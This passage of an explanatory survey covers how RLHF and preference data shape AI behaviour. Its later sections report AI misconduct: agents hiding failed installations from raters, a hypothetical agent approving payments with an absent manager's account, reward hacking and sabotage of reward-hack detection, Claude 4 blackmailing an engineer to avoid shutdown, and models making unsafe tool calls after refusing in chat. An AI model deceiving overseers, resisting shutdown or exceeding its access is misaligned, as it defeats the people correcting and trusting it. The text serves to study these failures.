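The evidence suggests that models can become sycophantic without a preference stage of their own, and that preference training can then make them much more or much less sycophantic, depending on the pairs. How much human raters contribute is still unclear. Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through its training, but its reward model had learned from both human and AI judgements, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the human ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured what raters reward but didn't train a model on those raters' choices. Yang and colleagues compared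 models before and after each stage without varying the data. Blank and colleagues varied the data but used AI-written pairs without human judgements.

A decisive experiment would start from a base model and fine-tune it on examples written by people, so that no earlier preference training could influence the result. Researchers would then train copies of the model on the same pairs of answers, with each copy's labels coming from a different source, such as ordinary raters, raters given the correct answers, or a random process. If the ordinary raters' labels produced more sycophancy than the informed raters' labels, the raters' mistakes would be the cause. Researchers would need to repeat the training runs and use several sycophancy tests, since the results for Olmo 3 show how much the choice of test matters.

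#### Reducing sycophancy without raters

Developers can reduce sycophancy without knowing where it came from. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a reward that requires neither raters nor correct answers. A model answers the same true-or-false question many times and predicts each time how often it will answer "true". An answer earns more if it is more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "true" but the typical prediction was 45%, "true" earns $\log(0.60/0.45)\approx0.29$. The model also earns a reward for accurate predictions, and the method didn't work without it.

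The method assumes that an answer given only to please the user will not be surprisingly common. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results were comparable to those of two methods that train on correct answers, but took considerably more computing time. Because the reward favours what the model believes, it can't correct the model's false beliefs.

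### Raters who cannot check the answer

Raters can approve a wrong answer because it looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such answers more convincing. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. The researchers trained the story model twice, once with a reward model based on judgements of such arguments and once with a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

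People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, which they could read, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
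|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more correct. With the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's story answers, which is worse than chance. They spent as long on the trained models' answers as on answers from before training, so they hadn't become careless. The trained story model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

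An agent can gain more approval by becoming more persuasive than by becoming more accurate. As a made-up example, suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 41% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60.5%. If the agent becomes persuasive enough that raters approve 65% of its wrong answers, the overall rate rises to 72.5%. To reach that rate through accuracy alone, it would have to raise its share of right answers from 50% to 81%.

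#### The attempted replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the story experiment had serious flaws. During training, the code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have known the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the story, so it couldn't check whether an argument was true and could only reward it for sounding good.

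Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their data doesn't quite support this. When they kept the new model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning also mattered.

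They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problems. So the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues built. It shows what can happen when neither the agent nor the reward model has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it isn't a good estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, because most developers would try to supply that information. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less.

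#### AI critics

Raters can check more if something points them to likely errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI models at OpenAI to critique code. For code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had labelled flawless, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

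The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a good answer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A critic helps most when the rater can check a specific complaint, for example by running the line of code, because a critic trained on human preferences may also learn to sound convincing. These results are about finding errors, so a developer would still need to test whether agents trained on the assisted comparisons are right more often.

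Automatic detection cannot yet replace better checking. Wen and colleagues tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect bad code. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model.

### Raters who do not see everything

People who rate agents often see only a report or log of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that depends on it. The agent gets 1 point for the driver and would get another 10 for CUDA. It loses 5 points if the installation fails and 1 more if it hides the failure. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages.

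If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, either the agent stopped after the driver or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The rater's suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. With a 50% chance that the installation works, the agent's choices have these average values:

| What the agent does next | True value | Value to a rater with 50% suspicion | Value to a rater with 90% suspicion |
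|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

It is best for the agent to try to install CUDA and log any errors. But when an installation fails silently, the rater thinks there is an even chance that the agent never tried, and she gives it more credit for hiding errors than for logging them. RLHF would therefore teach the agent to hide errors, however many comparisons she made. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent earns a higher score by making its work look better than it is. Hiding errors would no longer earn more credit if the rater put the chance that the agent never tried above 83%.

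But suspicion can also cause bad behaviour. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver. The rater with 90% suspicion would value stopping at −4.4 and a logged attempt at −2.5, so the agent would learn to attempt an installation that usually fails, just to leave a record. Accepting a worse result to make a better impression is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and RLHF settles on an agent that isn't truly the best, that agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same applies to DPO.

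The researchers also told the reward-learning program exactly what the rater could see and believed. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the informed version found it three times, once by luck. The informed version failed in the table's 50% suspicion case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the comparisons can't show whether the rater values the two successes differently. With real raters, the developer would also have to find out what each one believes about what she can't see. It's simpler to record errors where the agent can't suppress them and show raters the record.

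### Judging after the consequences

A rater can also wait to see how the agent's work turns out. Suppose a shopping chatbot doesn't know whether a laptop can handle video editing but tells a customer that it can. The customer may rate the conversation highly, then change her mind when the laptop keeps freezing. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for making users too optimistic, because those ratings depend on how users expect things to turn out.

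Waiting for real outcomes would slow down training, so the proposed method simulates them. A person or a language model talks to the chatbot, then sees a simulated result of following its advice, and only then gives a rating. This could help with all three kinds of mistake, because the rater might see a business fail after the chatbot flattered its plan, a program crash in use after passing a few simple tests, or a computer become unstable because of a failed installation that the agent hid.

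The ratings can only be as good as the simulation. If a language model writes the outcome and makes the same error about the laptop as the chatbot, the simulated laptop will edit video without trouble. Developers therefore need to compare some simulated outcomes with what happened to real users. They should also simulate several outcomes for each piece of advice, because good advice sometimes turns out badly.

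## When raters disagree, and when preferences differ from values

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Suppose 60% want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, and each rater always votes for the kind they want. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula would then score brief answers $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ higher. It could learn the same gap from raters who all had only a slight preference for brief answers, so the split can't be inferred from the scores.

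Optimisation turns this small gap into a large difference in behaviour. If the starting model writes brief and detailed answers equally often, ideal RLHF produces brief answers 60% of the time with a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, but 98% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Best-of-16 returns a detailed answer only if all 16 candidates are detailed, which happens about once in 65,000 requests. The best-of-16 result would be the same with a 51% majority, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Raheja and Pochhi use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where there is no KL penalty and only one answer is left.

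Varying the length of answers doesn't necessarily satisfy more users. If 60% of users prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, an agent that always answers briefly satisfies 60% of them. An agent that answers a random 60% of requests briefly and the rest in detail satisfies users only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). To do better than 60%, the agent has to find out which kind of answer each user wants.

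### What a single score adds up

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. They prove that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

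The Borda count can produce odd results. If the example had a third answer that was detailed but rambling, people who want brevity would rank the answers brief, detailed, rambling, and people who want detail would rank them detailed, rambling, brief.

| | Wins against brief | Wins against detailed | Wins against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
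| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now scores the detailed answer highest, although 60% of raters still prefer the brief one. The rambling answer has changed the winner even though nobody ranks it first. Raters who want brevity could exploit this. If more than a third of them pretended to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the brief answer would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this incentive to misreport.

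Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to people. In the researchers' main example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and would rather see something else. Suppose the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but the information loses 80% of comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

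Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The ranking will be correct if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant doesn't meet that condition, because it matters a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, because it would favor whoever has the most extreme ones.

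A reward model can score one answer above another even when every rater preferred the other. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, which score an answer as a weighted sum of its features. The same weights apply to every answer, so the best fit may reverse a pair that all raters agree on in order to reduce the loss on other pairs. It may also miss a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when a linear model could represent it.

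The proof assumes that raters rank all the answers and that a linear score could describe each rater's ranking. It shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in the large neural networks that developers train. Ge and colleagues construct a different rule that always respects both unanimous votes and such majority rankings, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes linear programs whose solutions also do so.

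### Majorities that form a cycle

No set of scores can represent circular preferences, and a group can have such preferences even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, barring ties, some set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1.

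That second result assumes that at least three raters each draw a ranking at random. Either all rankings are equally likely, or more attractive answers tend to rank higher, but no answer can be more than a fixed number of times as attractive as another. Most of the texts a chatbot could write in reply to a real request are plainly bad, so cycles are probably rarer in practice. A cycle among mediocre answers does little harm if another answer beats them all, though under the same assumptions such a winner also becomes unlikely.

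Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, uses a network to predict which of two answers people would prefer, instead of giving each answer a single score. Training then looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. In the cycle, this mix gives each answer a third of the time. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists several advantages of maximal lotteries, including that adding a near-copy of one answer doesn't change the chances of the others. In the earlier example, the brief answer wins whether or not the rambling one is included.

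Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it works only when no single answer wins a majority against each of the others. If one does, and there is no KL penalty, the agent gives that answer every time, so the 40% who want detail would still get brief answers.

### How far average welfare can fall short

Developers might accept some unhappy users if the average user did well. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far RLHF can fall short of even that goal. They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any agent could achieve to the average utility the trained agent achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

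In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$. The number $k$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers, however many users take part. Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this.

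| $k$ | Chance that a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the result worse because they hide weak preferences. A person who wavers between two answers shows that she doesn't care much which she gets, and perfectly reliable choices would remove that evidence. For example, let $k=5$, and suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks A, and the second picks it 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. The votes therefore look random, even though A is worth 0.20 to the average user and each other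 answer only 0.08.

With a KL limit, RLHF can do far worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the two answers the agent can realistically give. Even in this example, Nash learning's distortion stays within the lowest bound that any method can guarantee. The example requires the compared answers to come from a very different mix than the agent's own, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two mixes match. Their result is another reason to collect comparisons on the agent's own outputs.

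### Who gets to choose

All these results are for a fixed group of raters, but the developer chooses that group. According to Ziems and colleagues, many preference judgements come from a very small pool of people, sometimes employees of the organisation that builds the model.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much this choice matters. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers encouraged participants to bring up values and controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer.

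The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement is noise, since the order of the top ten also varied considerably across random samples of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a sample of participants choose the model they rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited everyone. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a poor model. The US population as a whole did worse when only men chose than when a representative sample did. A sample of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the whole population than a representative sample of the same size, but worse for non-white participants.

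No model was everyone's favorite. The most popular one in the US was the top choice 45% of the time when it appeared with three random others, compared with 25% by chance. PRISM participants sometimes gave identical exchanges very different scores, so the other 55% reflects some inconsistent scoring as well as real differences in taste.

#### Beyond PRISM

PRISM's participants all spoke English. According to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), over 65% were white and more than 40% came from the US or UK. The survey behind Community Alignment was more representative. In it, 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

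Opinions varied widely within all five countries. Answers from the 21 language models in the study varied much less, and only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range of the models' English answers. Sets of four answers drawn independently from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% for sets written together to be diverse. Even a perfectly representative group of raters would therefore leave some preferences unrecorded, because raters can choose only among the answers that models give them.

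PLURAL covers more countries by starting from an existing survey of values. Agarwal and colleagues took the responses of 100 people in each of 20 countries and used language models to turn them into about 500,000 pairs of answers. No person compared the answers. Instead, the answer that fitted the person's survey responses was labelled as preferred. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from 78% of the time using the generated pairs, compared with 89% using the original survey and 20% by chance. The pairs therefore preserved much of the difference between countries.

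### Ways to respond to disagreement

#### Separate models for groups or individuals

If groups want different things, the developer can train a different agent for each. Agarwal and colleagues did this with DPO for five countries and reduced the distance from each country's measured cultural profile by up to 27.7% compared with other methods. The profiles came from a study of middle managers, and the AI judge that scored the answers was one of the three models that had written the training pairs. But in blind tests, human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the new answers more typical of their country's values. However, the researchers had selected the prompts on which the two models being compared differed most, and the evaluators may not have preferred the answers they found typical.

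A national model also leaves the original problem unsolved, because raters within a country disagree too. If 60% of one country's raters want secular advice and 40% want religious advice, strong optimisation can produce a model that gives all of them secular advice.

Narrower groups help with this, but people belong to several at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to train one agent that accounts for all of a user's groups. They prove that, with enough data, the agent matches the lowest distortion Gölz and colleagues showed to be possible, and does so for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1, so the group loses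 almost nothing.

The test used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the new method. This means the best single policy for that group would have been worth 28% more to its members than the learned policy in the first case, and 8% more in the second. The test was small, and the method needs each user's group memberships both in training and in use. It can't help if group membership is unrelated to preferences.

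Modelling individuals takes more data than most people provide. The median participant in PRISM made 19 comparisons, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. A personal reward model must therefore learn mostly from other people's choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that even a small amount of information about who made which comparison can improve a shared agent. Its method uses pairs of comparisons by the same person, so it can't be applied to HH-RLHF, which doesn't record who made each comparison.

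Personalisation also assumes that people want different things. If they only disagree about what "helpful" means, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question instead. For something as simple as length, letting users choose in a setting would avoid the guesswork.

#### Models that predict the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a whole distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives an average $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the predicted chance that raters prefer A to B is

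$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. A large spread warns the developer that something missing from the data divides the raters.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models then scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. In the table, "cautious" means the researchers used a score near the bottom of the predicted distribution (the lowest 1%) instead of the average.

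| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution roughly halved the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers, and lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by 2 percentage points compared with the ordinary model. The model did this without data on which raters had judged what. The researchers didn't train an agent with these scores, so we don't yet know whether the benefit would persist under optimisation.

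But cautious scoring penalises any answer that divides people, even a valuable one. The Pell Grant information is worth −1 to most users and 10 to a few, so its cautious score would be −1 and the chatbot would still leave it out. A predicted spread is more useful as a sign that someone should look into the disagreement than as an automatic rule.

#### Written principles with public input

The public can also help write the principles that an AI judge applies in constitutional AI. Anthropic tried this in a 2023 project, *Collective Constitutional AI*. PRISM's participants also each wrote a short "constitution" for an AI model, and factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness were common themes across them.

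People can read a written principle, argue about it and change it, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. A principle can also describe a compromise, such as giving a brief answer and then offering more detail. When raters compare answers, they can show support for that compromise only if one of the answers happens to use it.

However, agreeing on principles doesn't settle how to apply them. Nearly all PRISM participants said factual answers were important, with an average rating between 86 and 89 out of 100. But the priorities they stated in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a model in conversation. Ratings of whether an AI should reflect their own values averaged 54 and were spread widely on both sides. Somebody also has to combine the public's proposals and decide which principle wins when two conflict, and this raises the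 same problems as voting. Kirk and colleagues add that people may reach different conclusions when they deliberate as a group than when they answer alone.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even perfect aggregation would only give people what they prefer, which may not be good for them or for anyone else. Some preferences are uninformed. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want humanlike chatbots despite evidence that these can do harm. Others are adaptive, meaning people have adjusted them to fit limited options. A student who has long assumed she can't afford college might vote against the Pell Grant information herself. Giving more weight to intense preferences wouldn't help her, because she has stopped wanting what she thinks she can't have. Some preferences also harm other people. A man who asks for a threatening message to a former partner would prefer a chatbot that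 writes it, and the partner isn't one of the raters.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes alignment with people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These differ in the student's case. Her vote reveals a preference for skipping the information, but she would probably want it if she knew what it offered, and seeing it is in her interest.

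*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferences as the target altogether. It argues that preferences lose much of the meaning of human values. A rater may reject one answer because it is cruel and another because it is dull, but a comparison records both rejections the same way. The paper also argues that some values may have no common scale. Someone might be unable to choose between a frank answer and a kind one, and still be unable to choose after a small improvement to the frank one. A single score can't represent this, because if the two answers had equal scores, any improvement to one would make it the preferred answer. Finally, the paper argues that the theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

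The paper instead proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A good teacher, for example, grades work on its merits, even when a pupil would like a higher mark. Developers already do some of this. OpenAI asked its raters to apply a standard rather than report what they enjoyed when it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

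#### The case for preferences

The case for keeping preferences at the centre is still strong. Outsiders can observe people's choices, repeat the measurement and check whether a developer followed the results. A developer's claim to know what users really value is much harder to check. Relying on people's choices also respects their judgement about their own lives, and a company that says it is overriding those choices for users' own good may be serving its own interests. The proposal to negotiate standards also relies on preferences, because the negotiators need some way to say which standards they favour.

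Many of the objections apply to badly collected preferences. A developer could tell the student what the grant offers before she votes, ask users again after they have seen the consequences of an answer, and include the people whom an answer affects. Besides repeating and rewording questions, a developer can check two other signs that Ghafouri and colleagues associate with genuine preferences: whether a preference predicts the person's behavior and whether it fits her related attitudes.

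#### What remains in dispute

Better conditions can correct ignorance, but they don't guarantee that a preference is acceptable. A prejudice can be well informed, stable and consistent, and so pass all these tests. Including the people it harms helps only if they have enough votes or if a rule from outside the vote protects them.

It is also unclear how much a developer may improve someone's preferences before they stop being hers. Whoever decides which facts the student should see, and how long she should reflect, can influence her answer. The alternative has a similar weakness, since somebody must decide who has a stake in an AI system and what happens if those people can't agree on its standards.

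The two views often lead to the same behaviour in everyday use, because comparisons are useful evidence about what people value even if they aren't the target. The views differ when someone wants a companion chatbot to insist that it is human, knows the risks and still wants this a year later. The chatbot should do as she asks if the target is informed preferences and nobody else is harmed, but it should refuse if the target is a standard for companions that includes honesty, however many comparisons favour the lie.

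## Behaviour that the comparisons do not cover

Even if every rater judged correctly and wanted what was best for everyone, their comparisons would cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. Two agents with different aims can behave alike in all of those situations. For example, an agent might pay a company's invoices and need a manager's approval for large ones. One version aims to follow the payment rules. Another aims to get invoices paid quickly, and has learned that asking the manager is the quickest way. The manager is available in every case that raters compare, so both versions ask her and look equally good. Then she goes on holiday and leaves her account logged in. The first version waits for her, and the second uses her account to approve the payment itself.

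More comparisons with the manager present would never distinguish the two versions. Sampling from real use helps, but it can easily miss rare situations. If one request in 10,000 involves an absent manager, a random sample of 10,000 requests has a 37% chance ($0.9999^{10000}$) of containing none. If the developer samples only chat conversations, no sample of any size will include the situation, because it arises only in agentic tasks, where the agent acts through tools such as email or a payment system.

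In situations that the human comparisons do not cover, the agent's behaviour depends partly on how the reward model generalises. In the ideal case, RLHF changes the relative odds of two behaviours only if the reward model scores them differently. If waiting for approval and approving its own action get the same score, the agent keeps the starting model's tendency to choose one over the other. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score.

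Comparisons don't guarantee good behaviour even in the situations they cover, because the KL-penalised solution makes a bad action rarer but not impossible. Longer tasks give the action more chances to occur. If an agent does something harmful in one of every 100,000 steps on average, and the steps are independent, this will happen in about one in 50 tasks of 2,000 steps, compared with one in 100,000 single-step requests.

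### From refusing in words to acting with tools

A chatbot that has learned to refuse a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with 384 harmful requests. Each request had a plain chat version and a version that named tools the model could use, for example to transfer money or change a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions. The last two columns count only requests that the model had refused in chat.

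| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat | The same, with safety reminders in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen3, for instance, refused 289 of the requests in chat and then made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

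The tool versions were worded differently from the chat versions, which could explain part of the gap. But Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used the same prompts and rules with and without tools in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Two models never broke the rules in text, but broke them up to 85% of the time with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out through a tool call.

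Gupta and colleagues also looked inside their models for a pattern of activity associated with refusing. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

These experiments show that comparing written refusals is a poor way to predict what an agent will do with tools. None of them varied the preference data, so they can't establish how much of the gap comes from missing comparisons.

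### Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment

The clearest test of preference training itself is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. It had four stages:

1. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where such cheating worked.
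3. They tested it for other kinds of misconduct that the training had never rewarded.
4. They applied RLHF with ordinary chat-like prompts and tested it again.

As expected, the model learned to cheat, but it also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

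RLHF then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misconduct continued in agentic tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that preference training had solved the problem.

Preventing the cheating worked, as did making the RLHF prompts more varied. A third successful remedy, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during the programming stage that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but other misconduct fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to act against people's wishes in general.

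#### Later evidence

In 2026 attempts to reproduce the first three stages with open models, the models readily learned to cheat, but cheating did not consistently lead to wider misconduct. These results cast doubt on how often cheating leads to other misconduct, but not on the finding that chat-based training can leave agentic misconduct in place.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless chat answers. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was instructed to format its answers to the same questions as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. The questions had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembled the insecure code in the training data. Training first on insecure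 code and then on up to 10,000 good chat answers also produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts had this format.

The results also weaken the case for inoculation prompting. It removed misconduct on standard tests, but some returned when a later prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even one with the opposite meaning. Less returned when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they show that misconduct can remain after training on good examples, but they don't test whether it remains after training on comparisons.

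*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that deliberately implanted bad behaviour survived general safety training at four of five model sizes.

#### The same gap in a released model

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a related problem, though nobody had trained them to misbehave. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in helpfulness and harmlessness used chat conversations without tools. They suggest that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

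They considered whether some part of the later training had rewarded misconduct, but this is less likely because misconduct continued to fall during reinforcement learning. They then tried to fill the gap by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples. The table gives its average rate of misconduct on three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Misconduct |
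|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with better reasoning about why | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the better-reasoned data | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The researchers also used their RLHF reward model to choose examples. This did even worse than the 15% in the second row, where an AI judge had checked only that the AI behaved well. They think the reward model, like Claude, was a poor guide to good conduct in these situations. So a developer can't assume that a reward model trained on chats will filter agentic behaviour well.

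The last row suggests that training data need not always resemble the situations in which the AI will be used. The advice conversations involved no tools, and the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. Yet 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations like the tests. The quality of the explanations mattered more. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct rose to 19%.

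The invoice example suggests why reasons might help. Both versions of the agent ask the manager, so asking doesn't show how their aims differ. An explanation that large payments need a second person's judgement fits only the first version, and implies what to do when the manager is away. But the researchers trained on examples rather than comparisons, and raters who compared explanations might reward the ones that sound principled.

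### Rating runs that take hours

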